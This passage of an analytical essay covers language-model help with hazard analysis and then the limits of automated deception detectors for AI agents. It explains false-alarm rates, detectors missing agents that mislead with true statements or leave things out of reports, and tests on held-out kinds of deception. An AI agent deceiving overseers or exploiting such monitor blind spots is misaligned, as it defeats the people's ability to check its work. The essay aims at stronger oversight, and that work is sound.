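None of these trials is a good test of foresight. Wu and colleagues told the models what had gone wrong with the car, and Lee and colleagues measured similarity to an existing worksheet. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) also judges generated scenarios by their similarity to past events, though it acknowledges that a plausible event may be unlike any of them. Scoring by similarity could therefore penalise a model for generating a new hazard. The paper's incident reports also come from a voluntary system, which favours hazards that people noticed and survived.

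Running the same model several times helps, but less than it would if the runs were independent. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026), models listed the parts of control systems described in patents. One query found 65.6% of the parts on average, and four differently worded queries together found 92.1%. Four independent queries would have found 98.6% (1 − 0.344⁴). The actual queries missed more than five times as many parts, which suggests that some parts were hard to find whatever the wording. Unlisted hazards are probably even harder to find, because no document contains them.

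A model's draft can also influence the people who read it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that analysts who start from such a draft spend most of their effort checking it (60–70%, an estimate rather than a measurement) and are less likely to think of hazards outside its categories. One remedy is for the analysts and the model to list hazards separately and then combine their lists.

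Separate lists would also let analysts estimate the total number of hazards from the overlap, as long as they remove the invalid scenarios first. Suppose the people find 40 hazards and the model lists 90 scenarios. Only 30 of the model's scenarios are valid, and 20 of those match hazards the people found. The estimate is 60 hazards (40 × 30 ÷ 20). If the invalid scenarios were left in, it would be 180 (40 × 90 ÷ 20).

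### Prompts and detectors

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity. Their work might be used to build an automatic detector for a broad category of behaviour, such as deception. Broad guidewords can lead analysts to hazards that nobody has listed, but this doesn't show that such a detector would catch kinds of deception that nobody has foreseen, because prompting an analyst is much easier than detecting a behaviour automatically.

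A prompt only has to raise a question for people to answer or dismiss, whereas a detector has to recognise each instance of a failure without their help, among many innocent actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of which are deceptive. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will miss five deceptive actions and raise about 10,100 alarms a day, of which only 95 will be real.

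The argument about breadth doesn't apply to trained detectors either. "Other than" covers everything because a person who has thought of a failure can always file it there. What a program detects depends on the examples its developers used, even if they call it a deception detector. If those examples were all false statements, it may miss an agent that misleads people with true ones or leaves something out of a report. HAZOP's record is evidence that broad categories help people search, but it provides very little evidence that a program trained on examples of a category will recognise new kinds within it.

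Developers can test for this by keeping some kinds of deception out of the training examples and checking whether the detector recognises them. The number of kinds matters more than the number of examples. Suppose a detector recognises all five kinds that its developers kept back, and these are a random sample of the kinds that will occur. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could still miss up to 45% of all kinds. If it recognises all of 30 kinds, the limit falls to about 10%. But developers can't draw a random sample, because they would have to draw it from all kinds, including those nobody has thought of.

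An advantage of detectors is that nobody has to foresee the scenario, as when a vision network's low confidence flags a picture of an aquarium. A deception detector could work similarly if all kinds of deception produced a common internal signal. Research on emergent misalignment gives mixed evidence about whether harmful behaviour has such a signal, and the answer for deception may be different.

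Analysts can also apply the prompts to the detector itself, because its design intent is clear. It should raise an alarm for every deception, in time for someone to act. "No" means that it raises no alarm during a real deception. "Late" means that the alarm comes after the harm. "As well as" might mean that it also raises an alarm when a model writes a story about a liar. The team should also apply the prompts to the people who receive the alarm, since OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June 2026 and advised letting the run continue.
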